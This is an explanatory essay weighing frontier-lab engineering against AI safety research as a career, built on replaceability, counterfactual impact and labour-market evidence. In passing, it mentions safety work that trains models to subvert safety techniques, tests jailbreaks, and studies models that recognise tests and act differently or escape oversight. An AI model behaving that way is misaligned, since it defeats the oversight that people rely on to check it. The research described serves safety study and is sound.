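# Replaceability and capabilities spillover: lab engineering compared with AI safety research as a career choice

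## The two kinds of job and the question between them

Replaceability and capabilities spillover are two ideas people use when choosing a career in artificial intelligence. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do much the same work if a person turned a job down. Capabilities spillover is the contribution that safety work, or skill gained in it, makes to more powerful AI. Both ideas come up mostly when people who can program choose between joining a company that builds the most capable models and joining a group that does safety research. These people think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended, and they want their work to make that less likely.

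Suppose a software engineer in London who worries about advanced AI has two job offers. One is from a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models. The other is from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of those models. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* lists a base salary of £250,000 to £435,000, plus equity. The AI Security Institute's posting *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which has a June 2026 deadline, lists £85,000 to £95,000 at the expected level, plus a generous pension. The engineer would probably learn more about frontier models at the lab, but would also help build the technology that worries them. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends against taking the lab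 job in every case. Other advisers make exceptions, mostly for safety roles.

### What people do all day

A capabilities engineer works to make models more powerful or to finish the next one sooner. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Engineers on Anthropic's pretraining team trace hardware errors and network faults, build dashboards that show the state of a training run, and test ways to shorten each training step. They are on call during launches, sometimes in the evening or at weekends. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* role covers more exploratory work. Its sample projects include spreading a training job over thousands of chips and comparing the computation needed by different versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Much of this is unglamorous infrastructure work, but cutting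 the time per step by a tenth lets the same machines do about 11% more training in a month.

An engineer on a lab's safety team uses many of the same tools for a different purpose. Sample projects in Anthropic's job post *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* include training language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to see how well they can do it, and building tools to test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic looks for significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with safety research. Other safety work at labs is closer to product engineering. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that labs treat research and implementation as distinct safety roles. Implementers build safeguards that worked in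 experiments into live products, without making the model worse at coding or less accurate. According to MATS Research, people cannot learn this work outside a frontier lab, and labs fill these roles largely from their own engineering staff.

A safety research scientist mainly chooses research questions and designs studies to answer them. The AI Security Institute hires scientists and engineers for the same team, which studies, among other things, whether models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The scientists follow the literature, propose experiments, analyse the results and write them up, while the engineers build the systems that let those experiments run quickly and at scale. Some scientists hardly work with models: *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a theoretical branch whose members prove theorems or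 reason about how future systems might behave. Labs also employ scientists, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a job that involves both producing publishable results and putting promising techniques into the models the company deploys.

Nonprofits and government institutes employ both researchers and engineers, and the daily work resembles that of a lab's safety team. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer* (2026), a job posting from an American nonprofit, describes an engineer who runs experiments on language models, builds the tools for them and turns the results into papers. Before models are released, staff at the British institute also review the labs' own risk assessments, which the labs cannot credibly do themselves, and see some of the models. Even so, a lab can usually offer more. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists stronger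 models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues among the advantages of doing safety research inside a lab.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have recently changed daily work in these jobs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the same study in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds that engineers' code contributions rose fivefold in six months, and that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model, waiting for a person. The AI Security Institute now requires both scientists and engineers to be able to supervise agents and check their work. An engineer who accepts an offer today therefore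 contributes judgment and attention more than typing, and any estimate of what one person adds has to take this into account.

### Two divisions that people run together

Choosing between lab engineering and safety research involves two separate choices. One is between engineering and research, which differ in the daily work, and the other is between capabilities and safety, which differ in what the work is for. Jobs exist in all four combinations.

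| | Mainly engineering | Mainly research |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Keeping large training runs fast and reliable | Looking for better model designs and training algorithms |
| **Safety** | Building tests, monitoring tools and safeguards | Designing studies of how models escape oversight; proving theorems about safe algorithms |

The two kinds of job are hard to separate. *Research scientist vs. research engineer* gives the usual rule, that the scientist has the original ideas and the engineer sets up and runs the experiments, but adds that some teams draw no distinction. Google DeepMind advertises posts on its safety team as "member of technical staff" and expects some people to lean towards engineering and others towards science. Anthropic wants its pretraining engineers to enjoy a roughly even split between the two. Safety work also needs engineers. Robert Wiblin's summary of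 his interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, reports growing demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

The line between the rows matters much more for someone worried about risk, and it is also unclear in places. The stated goal of OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* post is to build "safer, more capable base models", so the post belongs in both rows. In another safety posting, OpenAI invites applicants who have only worked outside safety, so people can evidently move from one row to the other. Companies may also encourage people to move the other way. 80,000 Hours has heard of applicants for risk-reducing posts whom a company steered towards different roles during the application.

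Frontier capabilities work happens inside the labs more or less by definition, while safety work happens both inside and outside them. Someone can therefore choose to work at a lab but not on capabilities. Most lab jobs fall on the capabilities side, though. 80,000 Hours counts sales, marketing and human resources there along with model training, because they all help the company grow and so reach powerful AI sooner.

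### Direct and counterfactual impact

The replaceability argument began with doctors. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Direct impact is the good or harm done by the work a person does in a job, which here is 100 lives saved. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. If this surgeon had chosen another profession, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, and many of the patients would have lived anyway. If the other surgeon would have carried out 90 of the operations equally well, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is 10 lives saved.

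An older version, *Replaceability* (2012), illustrates the idea with a surgeon's career. A surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, performs about 4,000. Suppose she tires of the job and retires at 47. The other doctors work somewhat harder while the hospital looks for a replacement, and other surgeons save the roughly 2,000 people she would have saved.

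Replaceability is what separates the two measures. A topic page on the EA Forum defines it by how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. If the change would be small, the person is very replaceable. The concept doesn't determine how large that change is, and 80,000 Hours stresses that the surgeon example proves only that counterfactual impact is smaller than it looks. Counterfactual impact could be half of the direct impact, which would still be large if the direct impact is large.

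The surgeon example leaves out two further factors. One is career capital, which means the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make a person more useful in later jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks it can matter more than direct impact early in a career, when a person's work does not yet have much effect, and ranks frontier labs among the best places to acquire it. But colleagues also shape a person's beliefs, and someone who joins a lab with serious worries may lose those worries for social reasons.

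The other is capabilities spillover, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers widely regard this as a safety technique, because it makes models do more of what people want. It also made chatbots much easier to sell, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field. A safety researcher can therefore help speed up the field too, though less directly than a capabilities engineer does.

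### The argument in premises

With these terms the case against the lab offer takes this form:

1. Frontier labs will hire many engineers whatever any one applicant decides.
2. So one more engineer adds little to what a lab would have done anyway.
3. Engineering skill at a lab serves capabilities directly, and so brings dangerous systems closer.
4. Safety research posts are harder to fill, so a person who takes one adds more.
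5. So the safety post is the better choice for someone who wants to reduce the risk.

Each premise sounds plausible alone, but the second and third are in tension because replaceability reduces a job's harm and its benefit equally. If another engineer of equal skill would write the same code a month later, the lab loses almost nothing when this one declines the job, and the world gains almost nothing.

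A little arithmetic makes this plain. Let *r* be the share of the engineer's work that someone else would do anyway, so that

counterfactual impact = (1 − *r*) × direct impact.

Suppose, with invented units, that the work does 10 units of harm by bringing dangerous systems sooner and 4 units of good by helping a comparatively careful company keep up with its rivals. The direct impact is −6. The counterfactual impact is −3 if *r* is one half, −0.6 if it is nine tenths, and zero if it is one. Replaceability therefore reduces the net harm of taking the job but never turns it into a benefit. It is also inconsistent to set *r* near one to dismiss the benefits of lab work and then near zero to count its harms. 80,000 Hours found that some readers mistakenly used replaceability to dismiss the harm of a dubious job, while others used it to talk themselves out of a job at an excellent charity.

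The conclusion can still be defended, but only by two different arguments. Someone who puts *r* close to one should drop the third premise and argue that working at the lab changes little in either direction, so the safety post is the better choice if it does any good at all. Someone who puts *r* well below one should drop the second premise, and can then argue that lab engineering does real damage. The first argument is weaker, because some effects of a job do not shrink as *r* rises. The engineer keeps the career capital and the salary, and 80,000 Hours points out that if a person gives away 30% or more of their income, that money would very likely not have reached charity otherwise. A perfectly replaceable engineer who donates on that scale, or who moves into safety after three years with rare skills, might do more good than they would have done in the safety post. The second premise,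 taken to its limit, therefore becomes a reason to accept the lab's offer.

The benefits and the harms can fairly be given different values of *r* only if the engineer is easier to replace in one role than in another. An engineer who cares about safety might be easy to replace as a programmer but hard to replace as the person who objects in a meeting. People who say "better me than the alternative" have something like this in mind. According to *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, their case assumes that they will do the capabilities work no better than the next candidate would, and that they will improve safety where the next candidate would not. The first assumption is doubtful because a company makes an offer to the applicant it expects to perform best, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm.

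The fourth premise is also ambiguous. A job can be hard to fill because few people could do it, or hard to get because many capable people want it. The person hired is difficult to replace only in the first case. MATS Research found signs of both in safety research, where senior people were scarce and promising juniors were turned away.

So the choice depends heavily on *r* for each offer, and an applicant cannot infer *r* from the number of other applicants. 80,000 Hours considers it very hard to know in most cases, and suggests asking the employer what they would do if they could not hire the applicant.

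## What changes when a person turns a job down

When an applicant declines an offer, the employer may hire the next candidate, or it may find nobody suitable and leave the post empty. If it hires the next candidate, the comparison should include what that person would otherwise have done. A short formula can account for these effects for a single post, but working out the effect on a whole field takes a little economics.

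### One post

Let *V* be the value of the applicant's work in the post, *W* the value of the next candidate's work in the same post, and *E* the value of what that candidate does elsewhere if they don't get it. Let *p* be the chance that the next candidate fills the post after the applicant declines. If the applicant accepts, the total is *V* + *E*. If the applicant declines, the total is *W* with probability *p*, and *E* with probability 1 − *p*. Subtracting gives

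effect of taking the job = *V* − *pW* + *pE*.

The applicant's own alternatives are not in the formula. Someone with two offers works out the effect of each and compares them.

The first example is a safety post, with invented numbers. The applicant would do 10 units of good in it and the next candidate 8. If the applicant declined, there is a 90% chance that the next candidate would fill the post. Without the post, that candidate would find other safety work worth 4 units. The effect of accepting is therefore 10 − 7.2 + 3.6 = 6.4 units. An applicant who only compared themselves with the next candidate would estimate 2. The other 4.4 units come from the next candidate's other work (3.6) and the 10% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty (0.8).

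In a harmful post with the same *p*, suppose the applicant would do 10 units of harm and the next candidate 8. If the next candidate would otherwise write mildly useful banking software, worth 1, the effect of accepting is −10 + 7.2 + 0.9 = −1.9. If the applicant is a better engineer and would do 12 units of harm, the effect is −3.9, so a fifth more harm from the applicant roughly doubles the net harm. Replaceability does not discount the extra 2 units, because nobody else would have done that work.

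The answer depends just as much on where the next candidate goes. If they miss out on this post and join a rival lab, where they do the same 8 units of harm, the effect of accepting is −10 + 7.2 − 7.2 = −10. This is the full harm, even though someone else was very likely to fill the post. The argument that another engineer would do the work anyway therefore depends on what that engineer would do if they didn't get the job.

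The formula can also be written as *V* − *p*(*W* − *E*), which shows that the next candidate matters only through the difference between what they would do in this job and what they would do elsewhere. If the two are equal, *p* drops out and the applicant's counterfactual impact equals their direct impact. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about jobs that many altruistic people want. By taking such a job, an applicant either frees someone who would certainly have filled it to do other good work or, if there is no substitute, does work that nobody else would have done.

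The replaceable share *r* is *p*(*W* − *E*)/*V*. It is 0.36 in the safety example and 0.81 in the first harmful one, although *p* is the same in both. The freed candidate still does half as much good elsewhere in the safety example, but stops doing harm altogether in the harmful one.

Under the formula, accepting a harmful post can also have a positive net effect, which a flat discount rules out. If the applicant is a mediocre engineer who would do only 6 units of harm, accepting has an effect of −6 + 7.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, because it keeps a more effective person out. Few people who have received an offer can count on being in this position.

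In 2015, 80,000 Hours withdrew its early suggestion that the direct impact of taking a job is usually almost nothing. It listed the same three terms: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who misses out goes to work somewhere else.

Evidence on the size of *p* comes from *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024), which used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in small firms. It compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died. The affected firms had 0.34 fewer employees on average in the first year after the death and 0.12 fewer in the second, with no clear gap after that. Some workers in the comparison firms left for other reasons, so the death itself removed about 0.87 of a worker per firm in the first year. The firms made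 up roughly three fifths of that loss within the year, partly by hiring and partly by keeping more of their existing staff.

So for ordinary jobs *p* seems to approach one within two or three years. But Jäger and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that replacing a worker who died cost 65% to 278% of that worker's annual salary, with higher costs where few people nearby had the same skills. The firms had fewer than 30 employees, and the typical worker who died had the equivalent of an apprenticeship, so the figures are only a loose guide to AI jobs. An employer whose first choice says no is also better placed than a firm that loses someone overnight, because it still has a shortlist.

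*p* can also account for a delay in filling the post. If the applicant would have stayed for three years, and the post stays empty for four months before someone equally good arrives, the substitute covers 32 of the 36 months, so *p* is about 0.89.

### How much better the first candidate is

The gap between *V* and *W* depends on how ability varies among applicants. Robert Wiblin drew random applicant pools of different sizes for 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) and measured how far the best applicant exceeded the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the top applicant was a modest setback.

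When Wiblin instead used a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times as productive as the typical person, as with incomes, the gap widened as more people applied. A bigger pool contains more people who might come close to the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and with Wiblin's settings the second effect was larger. The best of 500 applicants could then be harder to replace than the best of 50. This requires a fairly wide spread of ability. The gap stopped growing with the pool once Wiblin narrowed the spread until someone one standard deviation above the median was about one and a half times as productive as the median person.

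It is uncertain which distribution fits real jobs. Wiblin suspects that the best people in difficult, creative work such as academic research differ a great deal, but mentions evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs like medicine. People often point to citations and incomes as evidence of very unequal talent. *Impact above Replacement*, a 2022 post about career choice, rejects that evidence because success leads to further success. For example, a paper with many citations attracts more whatever its quality, so citations could be very unequal even if talent followed a bell curve.

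Applicants are also not a random sample of the population, because people who would be bad at a job mostly don't apply for it and people who are far too good for it look for something more senior. The top applicants may therefore be closer in ability than either model suggests. When an employer hires many people at once, the last person hired and the first person rejected are closer still. In Wiblin's log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two, so someone who gets the last of ten places may be almost perfectly replaceable even when many of the applicants are outstanding.

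Noisy selection narrows the expected gap further. Employers rank people by interviews and tests rather than by the work they will later do, so whoever comes top was probably a little lucky on the day. When Wiblin tested this by multiplying each applicant's true productivity by a random factor, usually between 0.4 and 2.2, and letting the employer see only the result, the gaps shrank.

If assessments and ability are normally distributed, the expected gap in real ability is the gap without noise multiplied by the correlation between the employer's assessment and later performance. If that correlation is 0.5, the gap of 0.3 standard deviations falls to 0.15. The two candidates' true abilities still vary widely around their scores, so the runner-up would have done the job better about 45 times in 100. Under these assumptions, an offer is only weak evidence of being the best candidate.

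Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic about top candidates in the 2020 conversation. He thought it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability could at most halve the top candidate's impact. That may be right for a single senior post with a long trial period, but it is less plausible when an employer hires dozens of people after a few interviews.

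### The chain of displaced people

*E* is harder to estimate than it looks, because the next candidate may displace somebody too. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a software developer who takes a job at charity A. The next-best candidate for that job goes to charity B instead, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That person then goes to charity C and replaces someone who was probably not quite qualified for the work.

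Suppose the three jobs are equally important and four developers would do 10, 9, 8 and 7 units of good in any of them. If the best one joins, the charities get 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 units, and the weakest developer works outside the field. If the best one stays away, the other three fill the jobs and the charities get 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. The best developer therefore adds 3 units by joining, although the top two developers are only 1 unit apart. In the formula, *E* must be 2, not 9, because the freed developer's own contribution is also partly replaceable.

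The chain stops when someone takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, or when someone leaves the field. Koehler raised the second possibility with Todd. If there are only a hundred really useful posts and all of them would be filled anyway, a person who doesn't get one has nothing comparable to do, and the replaceability argument gets stronger. Todd accepted this, but added that the person could still take an ordinary job and donate part of the salary.

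*Impact above Replacement* distinguishes four ways of counting a person's impact, which give different answers for the best developer:

- The **naive view** counts everything the person produces: 10 units.
- The **single comparison view** subtracts what the next candidate would have produced in the same job: 10 − 9 = 1.
- The **replacement view** subtracts what a person who only just gets into the field would have produced: 10 − 7 = 3.
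- The **full outcome**, which the post calls the God view, compares everything that happens in the two worlds: 27 − 24 = 3.

The replacement view comes from baseball, where statisticians rate players by how many more games a team wins with them than with a readily available substitute. It matches the full outcome here because the differences between each person in the chain and the next add up to the difference between the first person and the last.

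The post tests the four views in a simulation. It creates two fields, each with a number of people and a number of jobs. People differ in talent and jobs differ in how much they let someone achieve, both log-normally, and a person's output is the product of the two. The most talented person gets the most productive job, the second most talented the next, and so on until the jobs run out. People without a job produce nothing. The simulation then picks one employed person at random from each field and treats the two as a single individual choosing between the fields. Each view picks the field where it puts the person's contribution higher. After 10,000 runs of each scenario, the views had chosen field A this often:

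| Field A | Field B | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | Full outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | The same | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 more talented people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 100 people, 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 200 people, 100 jobs | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

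The naive view goes wrong in the second and fourth scenarios. In both, the people with jobs in field A are more talented on average, so they produce more. But the people just below the cut-off are more talented too, and one of them would take the job if someone left. Because the naive view doesn't account for these replacements, it favors the crowded or talented field too often.

The third scenario matters most for the choice between lab engineering and safety research. One field has 1,000 people and 100 jobs, and the other has 100 people and 10 jobs, so both have ten people per job. The full outcome favours the large field 49% of the time, but someone who compares themselves only with the next candidate picks it 26% of the time.

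A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the people with jobs range from 10 to 20 in ability in both fields, but the large field has 100 of them and the small field has 10. Neighbours in the ranking are then about 0.1 apart in the large field and about 1 apart in the small one, so a person with an ability of 15 looks ten times less replaceable in the small field. But if they turn the job down, everyone below them moves up a place, and someone with an ability of about 10 gets in at the bottom. The total loss is about 5 in either field, made up of fifty steps of 0.1 in the large field and five steps of 1 in the small one.

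Safety research is a small field, so the gap between the person hired and the next candidate will often be large. Given the simulation, that gap is not a good reason to think a person adds more by taking a safety post if the next candidate is already in the field or would soon join it. The simulation doesn't rule out that some safety posts would stay empty, because it assumes that every job has a taker as long as people remain and that everyone moves up at once, so *p* is always one. In a specialised field, the chain can break after one or two steps because nobody can do the job that has just come free, and then the loss is larger than the replacement view implies.

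It is also unclear whether the replacement-level person for an interpretability researcher, for example, is someone who barely gets into interpretability, into safety research or into machine learning as a whole. The post gives only a 15% probability that the replacement view it proposes would noticeably improve the impact of people who choose careers to do good.

### The whole market

The German firms in Jäger and colleagues' study returned to their old size, but many of their new workers presumably came from other firms, which then had vacancies to fill. Nobody can trace all these moves, so economists ask how many more people a field employs in total after one more person joins it and everyone else adjusts. This number is called the net addition.

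It follows from supply and demand. Suppose a field employs *L* people, and one more person arrives who is happy to work at the going rate. Pay drifts down by *x* per cent. Employers now want more workers, and the elasticity of demand, *e_d*, is the percentage increase for each 1% fall in pay. Some of the people already in the field leave for better-paid work, and the elasticity of supply, *e_s*, is the percentage who go for each 1% fall. Pay stops falling when the new jobs and the vacated jobs together make room for exactly one newcomer:

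*L* × (*x*/100) × (*e_d* + *e_s*) = 1.

The new jobs alone number *L* × (*x*/100) × *e_d*, so

net addition = *e_d* / (*e_s* + *e_d*).

If the elasticities of supply and demand are equal, the field gains half a worker for each newcomer. If demand is three times as elastic as supply, it gains 0.75, because employers create jobs more readily than workers leave. If supply is three times as elastic as demand, it gains 0.25. If demand is fixed, *e_d* is zero and the field gains nobody, because the newcomer takes a job somebody else would have had. If employers would hire any number of people at the current wage, the field gains one worker.

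80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, treats one person's net addition to a field's workforce as an average over many possible cases. Say one arrival lowers the wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is an even chance that some employer takes on an extra worker at the lower wage but not at the higher one. The expected gain is then half a job. Employers don't respond to every tiny change, and most arrivals may have no effect at all. But if a thousand arrivals together change how many people a field employs, each has on average a thousandth of that effect.

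O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also estimates the net addition for several kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Net addition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of places, such as training as a doctor or barrister in Britain | About 0 | The rules set the number, whoever applies |
| Jobs with transferable skills, such as banking and consultancy | Below 0.5 | Other people can easily move to another industry |
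| Qualified doctors | 0.5 to 0.6 | Neither hospitals nor doctors respond much to pay |
| Charity work | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | People who strongly want this work stay when pay falls |
| Highly specialised posts, such as those at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Close to 1 | The employer cannot find enough suitable people |

The two entries for doctors show that timing matters. Turning down a place at medical school doesn't change the number of doctors, because another student takes the place. But when a qualified doctor leaves medicine, the number falls, because there are no spare qualified doctors to fill the job.

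These figures are informed guesses. Todd put the range for ordinary job markets at 0.2 to 0.8, and in 2020 guessed an average of 0.5, which Koehler called suspiciously convenient. Elasticities for single occupations are hard to measure. Among the studies O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites, one estimated the elasticity of nurse supply to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one at 0.1. If those numbers applied to a whole occupation with a demand elasticity of one, the net addition could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.91.

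AI jobs are hard to place in the table. Programmers can move easily between industries, which makes supply elastic. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects demand for specialised skills like theirs to be inelastic, because employers cannot easily do without them. Elastic supply and inelastic demand both push the net addition below a half. People who want to do safety research may stay in it even if the pay is poor, which would push the figure up. But a nonprofit with a grant for exactly five researchers has fixed demand until it raises more money, so it cannot hire a sixth, however committed the applicants are.

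American H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign graduates, provide a rare direct test. In some years employers have asked for more of them than the law allowed, and the government has allocated them by lottery. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, compared firms that won with firms that lost and found that one extra visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the firm. Winning therefore left a firm with fewer workers than losing would have, which the simple model does not allow.

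Results from a later lottery differed from Doran and colleagues'. A 2024 working paper by Mahajan and colleagues found no overall loss of native-born jobs at firms that won, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025), which compares the two studies. At firms with fewer than ten employees, a win was associated with gains of 0.46 foreign-born graduates, 0.18 native-born graduates and 0.37 native-born workers without degrees, or about one extra worker in all.

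The two studies looked at different firms. Doran and colleagues covered about 2,750 employers, which were larger than the typical visa user and had mostly obtained other visas in the same year. Mahajan and colleagues covered about 20,000, but had to infer from other paperwork which had lost. Small firms that struggle to hire may gain a whole worker, while large ones mostly swap one person for another. Neither study measures the net addition to an occupation, because a person one firm does not hire may find work at a competitor.

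### Hiring everyone who clears the bar

The supply-and-demand model assumes that employers hire fewer people when labour gets more expensive and more when it gets cheaper. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that many firms don't behave like this. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn money to donate it. According to Kuhn, Jane Street practises threshold hiring, which means that it hires everyone who meets its standard, as fast as it can find them, instead of filling a set number of posts. Someone who accepts an offer there therefore adds one employee without displacing another candidate, and if they decline, the firm has one fewer employee than it would have had.

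Kuhn admits that threshold hiring may be irrational, since a firm that wants more good people should spend more on finding them. But he thinks skilled technical workers are so scarce that higher pay might not bring in many more, and that firms with high margins can tolerate some irrationality. If firms do hire this way, people can't excuse taking a job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. An unethical firm that loses a recruit has fewer resources and can do fewer unethical things. Kuhn also argues that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out, in general, what would happen if a person turned a job down.

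Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Kuhn's post. He agreed that working in finance has a real effect and that many appeals to replaceability do more harm than good, but he asked what sets the hiring threshold. A trading firm should hire anyone who will make it money. Because traders compete for the same opportunities, they have to be better to make money when the industry is more crowded. The bar therefore rises slowly as more able people enter finance, keeping out others who would once have cleared it, and falls as people leave. To someone inside a firm the standard looks fixed, but the industry as a whole responds to supply in the ordinary way. Christiano would therefore expect a net addition much closer to the supply-and-demand figure than to one, even if a single employer followed threshold hiring strictly.

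Christiano also rejected the argument based on how hard it is to know the counterfactual. In his view, that uncertainty is a reason to distrust any simple answer, including "one more person does this work." He would start from the standard economic estimate and depart from it only with good evidence about the particular case.

Evidence from online job postings in the United States suggests that hiring standards move in the way Christiano describes. In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) found that employers asked for more education and experience during the recession that began in 2007, especially in the states and occupations where the number of available workers had grown most. Requirements also rose within the same job title at the same firm, and when soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan added to the supply of workers for reasons unrelated to local demand. A 2015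 version of the study attributed roughly 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the increase in job seekers.

In *Downskilling* (2016), Modestino, Shoag and Ballance found that when workers became scarce, employers dropped much of the extra education and experience they had been demanding. As a check, they looked at the American fracking boom, which drew workers away from industries unrelated to gas, and found that requirements fell in those industries too.

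This supports Christiano on the direction of the effect, but not necessarily on its size or speed. Advertised requirements differ from the standard in a technical interview, and a recession brings employers thousands of extra applicants rather than one. Todd's later view is compatible with both sides. A company that could profitably employ a thousand people but has only fifty may hire everyone above the bar for years, because its managers can't find and train people any faster. During that time, each recruit adds a full worker. Once the company reaches the size it wants, the ordinary market logic applies. The right figure therefore depends partly on how long a person would stay. If a recruit's net addition is one worker for the first two years and half a worker for the next two, someone who stays for four years adds 0.75 of a worker on average. Jane Street's hiring practices don't establish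 whether frontier labs hire in the same way.

### Discounting once

The net addition counts heads and treats every worker as equally good. To bring skill back in, let *n* be the net addition and *R* the value of the work of someone who only just gets into the field. A newcomer whose own work is worth *V* pushes out such a person with probability 1 − *n*, so

effect of joining the field = *V* − (1 − *n*)*R*.

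If *V* is 10, *R* is 6 and *n* is a half, the effect is 7. In a profession with a fixed number of places, *n* is zero and the formula gives the replacement view. With pure threshold hiring, *n* is one and the naive view is correct. The four views therefore differ less in principle than in their assumptions about how the labour market works.

*V* and *R* should be marginal values. In Todd's example, a country already has about 100,000 doctors. One more would treat less urgent cases than the average doctor does, because colleagues already see the sickest patients. In a small, young organisation, a new person may instead add more than the average member for a while, because each arrival lets the others specialise.

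It is easy to discount twice by accident. An applicant might reason that someone else would fill the post with a probability of 80%, keep a fifth of the impact, and then halve the result because the net addition in the field is a half. That leaves a tenth. But the chance of a substitute is already part of the net addition. Suppose that each post in a field has an 80% chance of a substitute, and that a displaced person leaves the field a quarter of the time and otherwise takes another post of the same kind. Then

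*n* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × *n*,

which gives *n* = 0.5. The first term is the chance that the post would have stayed empty, and the second covers everyone further down the chain. An estimate can start from *p* and follow the displaced people, or it can use the net addition for the field, but it should not multiply the two discounts together. For a lab job with a direct harm of 10 units and equally able candidates, either method gives a harm of 5, while the double discount would make it look like 1.

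## How hard lab engineering and safety research posts are to fill

Both ways of counting require an estimate of how easily an employer can fill a post. The case against the lab's offer assumes that engineers are plentiful and safety researchers are scarce, but the evidence for this is patchy. The labs' hiring figures are fairly good but cover whole companies, and most of the evidence on safety posts comes from interviews with people who were trying to fill them.

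### Headcount and pay at the labs

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a net gain of about 200 people a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. Both companies had grown at similar rates in 2023, when they were much smaller. Anthropic went from 85 people to 300 that year and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

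Many of OpenAI's planned new staff would work outside engineering. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the areas where most of them would work. It also mentions specialists who would help business customers use OpenAI's tools.

Rapid growth also makes staff turnover look worse than it is. An investor quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) estimates that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for roughly nine months. But a company that grows steadily from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months doubles about every eight months. Half its staff would have less than about eight months' service even if nobody left, so the estimate is not evidence that engineers leave quickly and need replacing.

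Pay is very high. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's average cost per employee at $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. That average covers all jobs, and much of it is shares rather than salary. EconoTimes reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's stock compensation rose by $1.9 billion, which the company linked to its growing headcount, while cash pay rose by $510 million. The salary in Anthropic's London pretraining advertisement is a better guide to what a lab will pay one engineer.

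When pay and employment rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply. In that sense AI engineers are scarce, and the labs would not pay so much if any programmer could do the job. But high pay also attracts applicants. Millions of people write software for a living, and many of them could learn the rest of the job. Some are also looking for work. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) notes that OpenAI was expanding while other American companies were laying people off or pausing hiring, often citing AI. A lab may therefore have to pay a lot for the candidate it prefers even when the next best is also good.

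Hiring time gives a rough value for *p*, the chance that the next candidate fills the post. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS Research, says interviews at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can last three to six months. Suppose an engineer turns down a job they would have held for two years, and the lab has to restart its search. The substitute then covers 18 to 21 of the 24 months, so *p* is between 0.75 and 0.88. It is higher if the runner-up is still available.

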